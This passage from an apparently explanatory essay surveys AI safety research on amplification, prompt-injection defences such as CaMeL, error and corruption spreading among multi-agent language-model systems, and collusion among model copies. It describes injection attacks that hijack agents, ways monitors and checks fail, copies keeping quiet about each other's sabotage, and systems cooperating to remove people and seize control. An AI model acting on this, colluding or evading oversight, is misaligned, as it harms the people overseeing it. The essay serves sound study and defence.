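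Wei Dai thinks that learning such things later from outside sources, as Christiano had suggested, only moves the problem. If the system learns from people in large pieces, they may be corrupted and pass that corruption on to it. If it learns in small pieces, it misses the same knowledge as before.

Christiano answered that a weak worker can be corrigible without being skilled. An AI system asked to make money might hack a bank, not knowing that its user would object. He regarded this as incompetence, provided the system did not hide what it had done or make itself harder to correct. He thought the small core of reasoning only had to avoid deliberate harm of that kind, and could understand people better as more workers joined. Wei Dai accepted that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigible, but still wanted to know whether such a system could learn to help people well enough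 to attract any users.

They also disagreed about what the workers would contribute. Wei Dai could see no way for a group to match a machine translator unless each person acted as a "human transistor", carrying out the translator's calculations and ignoring all their own knowledge of language. Christiano thought workers could do something closer to linguistics, asking whether a phrase is an idiom or how its meaning follows from its parts. Wei Dai pointed out that linguistics may be harder for a machine to learn than translation.

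He asked why researchers shouldn't program the reasoning directly if they have to write it out in such detail. Christiano gave two reasons. The reasoning might work but be far too slow to run, and amplification could train a faster model to imitate it. People can also do more with a small input than a hand-written rule can.

Christiano's best evidence that fragments are enough came from a game based on an idea of the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. Two debaters try to persuade a judge about the contents of an image that the judge can't see. One says that the image shows a cat because the animal has pointy ears. If the other objects, the first makes a simpler claim, perhaps that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano played three rounds and believed that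 an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as a strong sign that a group could classify the image by working in the opposite direction, from pixels up to the cat.

Working upwards from the simplest claims is much harder than judging a debate. The debaters see the whole image, so they know which claim to dispute, and the judge follows only one path. If each claim rests on ten simpler ones and there are five levels, the judge examines five claims, while a group that has to work out the answer for itself may have to examine 100,000. The group also has to think of which features to look for, such as ears.

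Such overhead matters because Christiano wanted safe systems to keep up with unsafe ones. He hoped the overhead of safety, as a share of the total, would shrink towards zero as systems grew more complex. He would have been pessimistic if it had stayed constant, even at 100% of what the unsafe system required. Hubinger, who proved the results about weak and strong HCH, thought low-bandwidth overseers were unlikely to be competitive and preferred to filter out dangerous inputs. According to Wei Dai, Christiano was evenly divided between high and low bandwidth.

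### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Even if no worker is ever corrupted, the group may still misbehave. According to Christiano, ideas and habits that spread well may take over as they pass from worker to worker, and some may amount to plans that nobody intended. He thought that applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups would probably deal with this problem, though he found it confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it.

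The group may also start pursuing a goal too single-mindedly. For example, it might work out what the user values and then ask which behaviour is best according to those values. Christiano later explained that the workers should instead ask what to do given that this is only their best guess about the user's values. They could then check with the user, and a worker would have a reason to stop if she noticed that her plan involved preventing "this meddlesome human" from interfering. He was not sure that a group could keep to questions of this kind throughout a long computation. At a minimum, someone would have to teach the workers which questions are dangerous, and that would require a better theory than anyone had.

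In 2018 Christiano offered a $10,000 prize for the best evidence that his approach would fail. One entrant pointed out that because meta-execution can carry out any computation, an attacker might write an input that works as a program, which the group then runs. Each worker would perform a small, sensible step, but together they would do whatever the attacker wants. Computer criminals already do something similar with return-oriented programming, taking over a machine without adding any code by chaining together fragments of the code already there. William Saunders, another participant in these discussions, added that small inputs may increase the risk, because workers who see only fragments are less able to notice that the input is a program.

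### Agents that plan without reading

The closest working systems defend AI agents against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. An agent summarising a customer's emails might find one that tells it to forward them all to a stranger. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a defence called the dual-LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. It pairs a privileged model, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text, with a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model's results go into a memory, and the privileged model can move them around by reference without seeing their contents. These references are pointers in the same sense as Ought's.

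CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this idea. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before anything untrusted arrives. The program can call the quarantined model to extract a detail, such as an address in an email. An interpreter labels each detail with where it came from and who may read it, and checks those labels before the program uses a tool. An email therefore can't rewrite the program, and if the rules for these checks are right, it can't cause the user's data to be sent to a stranger.

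The standard test is AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks such as booking travel, with attacks planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks while completing tasks about as well as before. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a less favourable rerun. CaMeL blocked every attack with its label checks on, but the number of tasks it completed collapsed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. In that category, hiding the text from the planner gave almost no protection by itself, and the rules about where data may go provided nearly all the protection.

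*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) suggests the same conclusion. Its system, TACIT, tracks what each piece of data may be used for, but uses a single agent instead of a separate planner and reader. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and failed only one attack trial. In that trial, the user asked the agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack. CaMeL's original evaluation recorded a successful attack for the same reason.

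The rerun also produced an example of an input that works as a program. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the checks off, the privileged model wrote a loop that queried the quarantined model for the next instruction and then used whichever tool that model named. Whoever wrote the file therefore controlled the agent, even though the privileged model never saw the file. No limit on what the privileged model reads could have prevented this, because its own code let the file's text choose the tools.

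### What such agents leave open

CaMeL protects the plan and, with good rules, the flow of data. It doesn't protect the quarantined model, which reads the whole email and may be misled by anything in it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes an agent that looks up a calendar and emails the result to John. An attack hidden in the calendar cannot change who receives the email, but it can change what the email says. Christiano, by contrast, aims to keep every worker's input too simple to be an attack. CaMeL's privileged model also reads the user's request in full, on the assumption that the user is trustworthy.

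Rules can miss harmful actions that look like permitted ones. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) considers a monitor that lets an agent pay only accounts on an approved list. The monitor stops an attacker from sending money to a new account, but not from making the agent pay an approved bill twice.

An attacker can also influence which part of a plan the agent carries out. If the agent plans to ask one question when a document's answer is yes and another when it is no, whoever writes the document chooses the question. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering. The amount of branch steering depends on the task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer and compares their plans with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo.

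| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Operating a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Uses of tools | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that a language model decides | 1.9 | 24.2 |

Two yes-or-no branches give an attacker at most four routes through a plan. With 24 branches, an attacker who can influence them all may have as many as 17 million. The planner wrote every route beforehand, so this is far safer than letting the attacker write the plan. But nobody can check 17 million routes by hand, and a planner that tries to cover every case may include branches that are harmful in combination.

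Most of these limits arise because the planner cannot react to what it has not read. The main criticism of the dual-LLM pattern in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) is that a planner holding only a reference to content cannot reason about that content. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that fixing the plan in advance works poorly for long tasks such as software engineering, because the agent has to look at the results of each attempt and change its approach.

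*Twin Agent* also describes designs that pass the planner a restricted version of the untrusted text. These are the nearest equivalent to a low-bandwidth overseer. If each answer the planner receives must be one of ten options, it carries about 3.3 bits, so eight answers carry about as much as Christiano thought safe. A long programming task could reach that limit in minutes.

### Chains, trees and networks under an input limit

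In a chain, workers' inputs grow unless someone limits the length of the notes. Suppose thirty people read a novel in turn, twenty pages each, and each adds a ten-word sentence to the notes. At about 2.6 bits a word, the second reader receives 26 bits of notes in addition to her pages, and the last receives 290 words, or about 750 bits. An attacker who controls several passages can put part of an attack into the notes early and finish it later. In terms of Christiano's formula, notes that preserve what earlier workers read discard nothing, so later inputs don't become simpler.

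Some chains avoid this because the task needs only a short record. In the million-step Towers of Hanoi run, the part of the input that changed between steps had about seven billion possible values, no matter how long the chain had run, which is above 10⁸ but far below 10³⁰.

Christiano's argument fits a tree best, because a helper with a fresh context sees only her sub-question, and the worker who writes it can leave out whatever might identify the parent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* gives a working example, where one planner calls others as tools. Untrusted text cannot enter the instructions a planner gives to those below it, so the original request and other trusted information fix every possible path through the tree, but branch steering is still possible at each level.

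The replies in a tree also need a limit, because together they can reassemble an attack that the helpers saw only in pieces. If three helpers each report the word they found, and the words are "not", "playing" and "solitaire", their manager reads the whole phrase.

In a network, this can happen to any worker. The same three helpers might all write to a fourth, who did not ask for their messages and cannot know that they belong together. If each of 100 workers sends a ten-word message to all the others, every worker reads 990 words, about a hundred times the safe amount. Sending only pointers delays the problem until workers open the pointers. A cap on what each worker may receive would enforce the limit, but after one ten-word message, a worker would have to reject all others unread, including any warnings about the first.

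## Whether corruption stays where it starts

Suppose an attack gets past these limits and corrupts one worker. The rest of the system can still do its job if the corruption is contained, which depends on who reads that worker's output.

### Who a corrupted worker can reach

In a chain, a corrupted worker can affect everyone downstream. If thirty people read a novel in turn and the fifth is corrupted, her notes can affect the 25 readers after her but not the four before. If each corrupted reader has a 50% chance of corrupting the next, the corruption spreads to about one later reader on average. If the chance is 90%, it spreads to about eight on average, and it reaches the last reader, who writes the answer, about 7% of the time.

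In a tree, a corrupted worker can spread the corruption to her ancestors through her answers and to her descendants through her questions. A worker at the bottom of Christiano's ten-level tree has nine ancestors and no descendants, while each of the ten workers just below the top has one ancestor and 111 million descendants. Corrupting descendants often adds little harm to the final answer, because they reply to someone who is already corrupted. It matters more if the descendants can use tools, or if the system stores their replies for other branches.

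In a tree, a corrupted worker can affect her siblings only through their common parent. If the parent sends out all her questions at once, the bad answer arrives too late to affect the siblings' questions. If she asks one question at a time, as in amplification, a corrupted first reply can affect every later question.

In a network, a corrupted worker can reach all her contacts at once, and they can then reach theirs. Strong HCH has some of the same risk, because a message can include a pointer to a worker in another branch.

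### Ten corrupted leaves

Suppose ten workers at the bottom of a tree are corrupted, the top is five levels above them, and each parent has a one-in-two chance of passing the corruption up. Each worker's corruption reaches the top with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. If the ten paths are independent, corruption from at least one worker reaches the top with probability 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, about 27%.

Real paths merge on the way up. If all ten leaves have the same parent, she is almost certain to be corrupted, but only one path leads from her to the top, so the chance of corruption getting there falls to about 6%.

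A larger tree also has more workers who might be corrupted. If parents pass on half of the corruption that reaches them, each extra level halves the chance that a bottom worker's corruption reaches the top. But if every worker asks ten questions, each extra level also multiplies the number of bottom workers by ten. If each of the roughly 1,100 random lapses expected in Christiano's ten-level tree counts as a corrupted worker, corruption reaches the top about 88% of the time when parents pass on half, even allowing for merging paths. When they pass on one in ten, the chance is about one in 100,000. The threshold for the share passed on is one divided by the number of questions each worker asks.

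Nobody has measured how often a false claim passes from one level of such a tree to the next, but *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) has a measurement for ordinary information. It examined 16,082 steps at which a research agent received search results and wrote its next turn. In the 550 cases with a single result, the agent mentioned it 57.1% of the time. At that rate, a false claim from the ten leaves would reach the top about 47% of the time instead of 27%. But the agent may have ignored many results because they were useless, and a persuasive falsehood may survive more often than those results did.

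Parents who drop answers indiscriminately lose true ones too. By one estimate, a tree with two levels of summarising keeps 53.6% of the findings that a single agent would keep, and a tree with three levels keeps 28.7%. But a single agent given 10,000 findings reads all of them, while the top worker reads only 100 summaries in a two-level tree and about 22 in a three-level one. If each item has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of reading nothing wrong is practically zero for the single agent, 13% for the top worker with two levels and 65% with three.

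That calculation gives a summary the same chance of being wrong as a single finding. It assumes that mistakes made lower down disappear when the workers who made them finish, so it leaves out mistakes that are passed up into the summary.

### Answers that are good at being passed upward

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued that some false answers would spread much further up the tree than others. A worker far down the tree might ignore her question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with an argument attached. If people find the argument compelling, they pass it up, whether or not it is true. At each level, the arguments passed up from below compete for a parent's attention. An exponentially large tree produces an enormous number of arguments, so the few that reach the top may be ones that people are extremely likely to repeat.

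Corruption can spread without anyone being malicious. Wentworth expected well-meaning workers to reflexively play down evidence against their own answers, as people do, and thought this would help those answers spread.

A small advantage at each level can make false answers common near the top of a tree. Suppose one answer in 1,000 at the bottom is false but catchy, and parents pass upward 90% of the catchy answers and 50% of the others. About 2% of the surviving answers are false after five levels, and about 26% after ten.

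Wei Dai questioned Wentworth's comparison with human organisations. In economic theory, large organisations work badly mainly because their members have different interests, whereas copies of one person share the same values. He asked why shared values and unlimited free labour would not be enough. Wentworth answered that small companies whose members seemed to want the same thing also had coordination problems. He thought people struggle to find good new ways of dividing problems, partly because they cannot easily judge who has done good work in a subject they don't already know.

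Another participant thought a cautious person at the top could spend more than 99% of the tree's effort on checking. She could forward her question unchanged to many teams, which would try different approaches and criticise one another. This would make the tree inefficient but not necessarily wrong. Wentworth replied that someone who cannot tell an expert from a respected fraud also cannot tell which critics to trust, and that delegating the choice only repeats the problem one level down.

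The same participant asked whether workers with a laboratory would do better, since experiments would expose some false answers, however appealing. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic. He also doubted that this kind of selection would cripple a group of copies of himself, because they would watch for it. But he distrusted that judgment, since most people probably think the same about copies of themselves.

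The discussion produced no measurements. Wentworth's argument requires parents to consistently find some false answers more appealing than true ones, even when they are trying to check. Checking could remove that advantage when the answer is easy to test, such as whether one number divides another, but it might not for a question such as why a character left her family.

### Fifty workers who can all write to one another

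In a network of 50 workers, each has 49 contacts. If a corrupted worker has a one-in-ten chance of corrupting each contact, she corrupts about five on average, and the chance that she corrupts nobody is 0.6%. If each newly corrupted worker then writes once to everyone else, the expected total rises from 1 to about 6, then 24, then 46.

The tree example assumed a one in two chance of passing corruption on. At the lower chance of one in ten, corruption from the ten leaves would reach the top only about once in 10,000 times. A corrupted leaf is safer than a corrupted manager because its only contact is its parent. A manager with ten helpers has 11 contacts, so if she can keep writing to all of them, she would corrupt about one on average.

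Epidemiologists call the average number of new cases that one case causes the reproduction number. An outbreak tends to grow if this number is above one and die out if it is below one. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, apply the idea to false claims spreading among language models and show that keeping the number below one can conflict with accuracy. Suppose each of 32 workers is right 65% of the time, independently of the others. A worker that takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. If each contact passes on a false claim 4% of the time, 16 neighbours give a reproduction number of 0.64. At 8%, the number is 1.28, and no network can reach 90% accuracy while keeping it below one.

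In their simulations at 8%, a false claim spread to at least seven workers in 27% of runs with 16 neighbours and 58% with 30. These figures assume that every extra link adds messages. If each worker instead splits a fixed number of messages among her contacts, extra links do not change the reproduction number. In the example with 50 workers, a limit of ten messages each would lower the reproduction number from about five to one, but it would also slow down honest workers.

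Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of grok-4.3, a model from xAI, on 36 invented yes-or-no tasks. One copy started with a false claim. It persuaded an average of 0.67 others when it had two contacts, 1.33 when it had four, and 1.67 when it had five, which is one in three contacts each time. However, the researchers told every copy how reliable its own information and the incoming claim were, and the copies followed those figures in all 420 decisions. The test therefore confirms that the number persuaded rises in proportion to the number of contacts, but it does not measure how easily a model is misled.

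### Faulty agents in real systems

An early experiment appeared to favour trees. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and tested them on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in flat groups whose members all talked to one another, and 5.5% in hierarchies. The paper's conclusion gives larger falls for hierarchies (12.1% and 9.2%, for two ways of introducing errors), but the ranking is the same.

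Each category contained only two systems, which also differed in other ways. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to a top agent that saw several versions of the same answer, but not every tree gives its top agent more than one version. They also found that faulty agents did more harm when they assigned tasks than when they carried them out. In one two-agent system, the programming score was 25.3 with a faulty task-giver and 29.3 with a faulty assistant.

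These models are old, and the designs ranked differently in a later experiment. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages instead of agents. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models on 100 tasks, including online shopping, office work and software repair. With damaged messages, a chain succeeded 3.3% of the time, a hierarchy 3.2% and a flat design 53.0%.

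In both experiments, the most resilient design let the final decision-maker compare more than one version of the information, although the designs' labels obscure this. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy had one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor had no other source if the worker's report was damaged. Their flat design was a chain with a second path that carried the worker's evidence straight to the agent making the final decision. This design succeeded about 42 percentage points more often than the others when they corrupted the content of the evidence after the paths split, but the difference was at most 0.3 points when they corrupted it before the split.

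Missing messages caused many failures, but agents were worse at noticing messages that arrived incomplete. When part of the content was missing, 76.2% of failures gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 26.3% when the content was corrupted. When the final evidence never arrived, every failure was noticed.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured the spread of corruption more directly. They introduced one false statement and counted an agent as having adopted it only if the agent's own output asserted or relied on it. They then estimated how likely an agent was to adopt the statement from one contact in one round, and how likely an agent that had adopted it was to abandon it later.

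| Topology | Adopt, per contact | Abandon, per round | Agents holding the error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with one central agent | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Layers | 92% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Layers with lateral messages | 85% | 2% | 82% |
| Mesh, with many direct links | 37% | 2.5% | 98% |

Agents in the mesh were the least likely to believe any one contact, but they heard the error from so many that nearly all of them adopted it. Lateral messages did not make the layered system worse, perhaps because agents also heard from colleagues who had not adopted the error. The estimated chance of adopting the error from one contact depends on the formula. A second formula put it at 100% instead of 67% for the star, although the final share of agents with the error was the same. Under either formula, agents almost never gave up an error once they had adopted it.

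Xie and colleagues derive that, in networks where every agent has the same number of contacts, an error grows at first if the adoption rate times the number of contacts exceeds the rate at which agents abandon it. With three contacts per agent and an abandonment rate of 2.5%, an adoption rate of 1% is enough. The general version of the rule does not work for a one-way chain. It predicts that the error will die out, which is true once the last worker has finished, but by then the error may have reached the answer.

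Mistakes that nobody planted spread in a similar way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded steps between the original mistake and the first visible symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In 90% of the failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, the run contained evidence against the mistake, but the agents did not use it.

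### Narrowing the routes

A fixed answer format limits what a corrupted helper can pass on. If she can answer only yes or no, she can lie, but she cannot send her parent an argument. The parent may reach a wrong conclusion but remains cooperative, so the error spreads without the corruption. The format also gives Wentworth's selection little to act on, because a false "yes" looks the same as a true one. However, it requires extra rounds and loses detail. To identify one of 1,024 possibilities, a parent needs ten yes-or-no questions instead of one ten-bit reply. A helper also cannot warn the parent that a question is based on a mistake.

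Short free-text answers leave a little more room for both warnings and attacks. The limit has to cover everything the parent reads, so each extra helper leaves fewer bits for the others. If ten helpers share 26 bits equally, each reply gets 2.6 bits, which is enough to choose among six options but not to explain the choice.

Asking several helpers the same question protects against false answers but can increase the risk of corruption. Suppose each of three helpers has a one-in-ten chance of being corrupted, independently of the others. If they answer yes or no, the majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. If they write freely, and reading one corrupted reply is enough to corrupt the parent, the parent's risk rises from 10% with one helper to 27% with three. Repetition therefore works best with a fixed format, and only if the helpers fail independently.

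Repeating questions uses up bandwidth. A parent who can read 26 bits can ask 26 yes-or-no questions once each, or eight questions three times each. If every worker in a three-level tree asks each question three times, the tree can cover only 512 pieces of material instead of 17,576.

Parents can also check answers before passing them on. If each worker in a tree asks ten questions and would otherwise pass on half of the corrupted answers she receives, she has to catch four-fifths of that half to get down to the threshold of one in ten. Checking a helper's claim about twenty pages may mean reading all twenty, which exposes the parent to whatever corrupted the helper. She can ask a fresh helper to check instead, but this takes one more reply, and she then has to trust the second helper.

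Zhou and colleagues fetched evidence again only when it failed a check. On runs with no faults, this used 13% to 15% fewer requests than fetching it again every time, with no loss of accuracy. The chain's successes rose from 0 to 18 out of 18 runs when only the first copy was corrupted, but stayed at 0 when the same fault also affected the new copy. Checks of this kind may also miss a false answer that looks complete and consistent.

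Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of checking in a three-agent chain that wrote programs. A faulty agent reduced the chain's accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%. Telling every agent to challenge the messages it received raised accuracy to 70.7%, and adding an inspector that corrected all messages raised it to 74.4%. Using both raised it to 75.0%.

Xie and colleagues instead added a layer that records where each claim came from and intervenes when an error starts to spread. The layer stopped the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs without changing who could write to whom. Like the inspector, it has to process the messages it protects, which in a large team is far more input than small-input safety allows. If the inspector is corrupted, it can alter every message in the system.

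## Whether copies of one model act together against the system's purpose

An inspector can fail even if nobody corrupts it. If it is a copy of the workers it inspects, it may overlook the mistakes they make, or share an aim that leads it to cover for them.

Collusion means that helpers coordinate to defeat the system's purpose. Suppose one helper answers a question about a chapter of the novel and another checks the answer. If both take an ironic remark literally, the wrong answer passes the check. This is a shared error rather than collusion, because neither helper intended it. Now suppose both would prefer the manager not to learn about the husband's debts. If each expects a copy of itself to keep quiet, both may leave out the debts without communicating. If they can write to each other, they can also agree on a false story. In all three cases the helpers are not independent, but cutting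 the link between them prevents only the agreed story.

### How many votes a panel of models is worth

If three workers are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always give the same answer.

Real workers fall somewhere between. Suppose they all give the same answer on 40% of questions and answer independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong 5.7% of the time. With nine such workers, the majority is still wrong 4.1% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for nine independent workers. Adding more workers cannot bring the rate below 4%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for models whose errors are all equally correlated.

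A standard formula converts the correlation between workers' errors into a number of effective votes. If N workers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the workers carry about as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent workers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models had about 2.2 effective votes.

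The majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. A majority of independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all miss fewer than one. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But on two other sets of questions, the models also fell short of the accuracy expected from independent judges, by 8 and 14 percentage points.

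Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, close to the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini.

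Forecasts show even stronger correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The table applies the formula to these figures, but its rows do not rank the groups because the figures come from different tasks.

| Group | Correlation | Three are worth | Nine are worth | Limit for any number |
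|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters, low end | 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Human forecasters, high end | 0.30 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Kohli's judges | 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Leading models, different providers | 0.42 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Three models making forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On open-ended mathematics, every model failed on the same 5.2% of questions, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from their correlations. Voting cannot correct these failures because no model has the right answer. A majority vote can also be wrong when at least one model is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right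 on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving copies different instructions to make them less alike does not work on competition mathematics. Each voter had a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. Giving workers different material may not help either. If thirty copies each read a different twenty pages of a novel, and the model tends to miss irony, all thirty can miss it and send the manager reports that agree.

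### Why amplification needs copies to cooperate

Amplification also relies on the copies sharing good aims. Christiano expected a group of copies of himself to be corrigible because each of them would be. A helper given one lemma may not know what the proof is for, and the worker who assigned the lemma may not have time to redo the work. If helpers withheld results or competed for credit, the workers who assigned their tasks would have to check everything, and the tree would lose much of its advantage.

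The copies' similarity is also a hazard if their aims are bad. Other copies can outvote one that goes wrong at random. But if training has given the model an aim that conflicts with the user's, the copies that write an answer, supply facts for it and check it may all share that aim. Each can then support the others by doing what it would want done if it were in their place.

Copies of one model may not need to communicate to act together against the system's purpose. Suppose two copies each learn that the other has sabotaged its task, and each must decide separately whether to report the other. The table shows how well each outcome serves the aim of the copy making the choice.

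| | The other reports | The other keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 1 | 3 |
| Keep quiet | 0 | 2 |

A copy that treats the other's choice as fixed does better by reporting, whatever the other does. But a copy that expects the other to reason exactly as it does can ignore the outcomes in which they choose differently. It gets 1 if both report and 2 if both keep quiet, so it keeps quiet. A designer who wants copies to report would therefore have to make mutual reporting better for them than mutual silence, not just reward a copy for reporting a silent partner.

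This reasoning holds only if copies have aims beyond their own tasks and recognise that they face the same choice. A copy with a different prompt or different evidence may decide differently, and then silence is risky for both. Measurements of correlated errors are not evidence that models coordinate in this way, because models can make the same mistake without having any aim.

### Drexler's argument that diverse systems need not collude

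Many AI safety researchers have doubted that one advanced system could keep another honest, because the two might collude. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that designers can prevent this. He considered superhuman question-answering systems that might try to deceive people, and assumed that developers can control what information each system receives during training and use. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints the argument with later comments, lists six conditions that affect whether such systems will collude.

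| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Practical reason for the harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Competing proposals improve the answer |
| Defectors | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Any critic can expose a bad answer |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
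| Communication | Free between any pair | A few limited channels | Fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Decisions | Repeated and observable | Single and hard to observe | Fixed models give stable results |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows the circumstances | Systems lack this knowledge | Training includes only what each task needs |

Drexler concluded that collusion is avoidable because the choices that make it harder are practical and often useful for other reasons. People could then apply untrusted systems to difficult problems, including AI safety.

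His first two premises depend on the third. If each of 20 systems has an independent 10% chance of exposing a plot, the chance that at least one does is 88%. If all 20 decide alike, the chance stays at 10%. A defector also has to convince someone, which is easy if it can point to a failed test, but where no test exists, Wentworth's doubt about choosing between critics also applies.

Evidence on correlated errors shows that models from different companies share many mistakes, which makes diversity harder to achieve. It does not show that they share aims. A critic trained to find faults has a different objective from a system trained to produce proposals, even if both make the same errors in mathematics. Telling one copy to act as a critic is weaker protection, because new instructions may not change the aims it learned in training.

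A tree with fresh contexts fits the remaining three premises fairly well, and better than the lasting workers of strong HCH do. Ignorance is the hardest condition to guarantee, because a language model may have learned from its training data how developers usually arrange such systems and can guess that a copy will check its answer.

Yudkowsky objected that people should not expect to prevent twenty systems much smarter than themselves from cooperating if all twenty would do better that way. He argued that the systems could model one another's reasoning and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return, while people could not model the systems well enough to take part. Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, rather than a general appeal to how smart the systems are. He also rejected the assumption that every highly capable system is a mind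 with its own long-term plans. Many could be good at bounded tasks such as engineering design or testing a plan for weaknesses.

Systems with unrelated aims could still make a deal to act against people, although another participant thought they would have no more reason to side with each other than with people. If two systems both expect people to switch them off, each may prefer to help remove the people and then toss a coin for control, since a half chance is better than none. Only exactly opposed aims would rule out every such deal, and Yudkowsky thought current training methods were far too crude to produce them. He also worried that systems built to catch each other's deceptions would have to think about deception, and preferred a system that thinks only about its technical task.

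Another commenter found Drexler convincing for large, carefully designed groups, but expected collusion to become almost certain between two unconstrained, highly capable debaters. That seems a fair reading of the six conditions, because two debaters who can see each other's arguments meet few of the conditions that make collusion harder. The weak point in Drexler's argument is therefore its reliance on designers to keep those conditions in place once capable systems are looking for ways around them.

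### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Drexler's assumptions include control over what systems learn, but an experiment by Cloud and co-authors (2025) suggests that such control is difficult. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the experimenters instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on the numbers alone and ask for its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before training, although its training data never mentioned them. Cloud and co-authors called this effect subliminal learning.

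They attribute this to the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output also moves the student towards the teacher in other respects. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how similar the teacher and student must be for the effect to occur, using small models that differed in starting weights, training data order, or both. The table shows how many students trained on a biased teacher's numbers favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the typical size of the effect in those cases.

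| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Subliminal learning does not strictly require a shared origin, but a shared origin makes it much stronger. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the gap to model-specific parts of the signal that have little effect on other models.

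Abilities can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model with extra training in counting letters answered general instructions. Student models with the same base model, trained on those answers, improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points in one set-up and 32.5 in another. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

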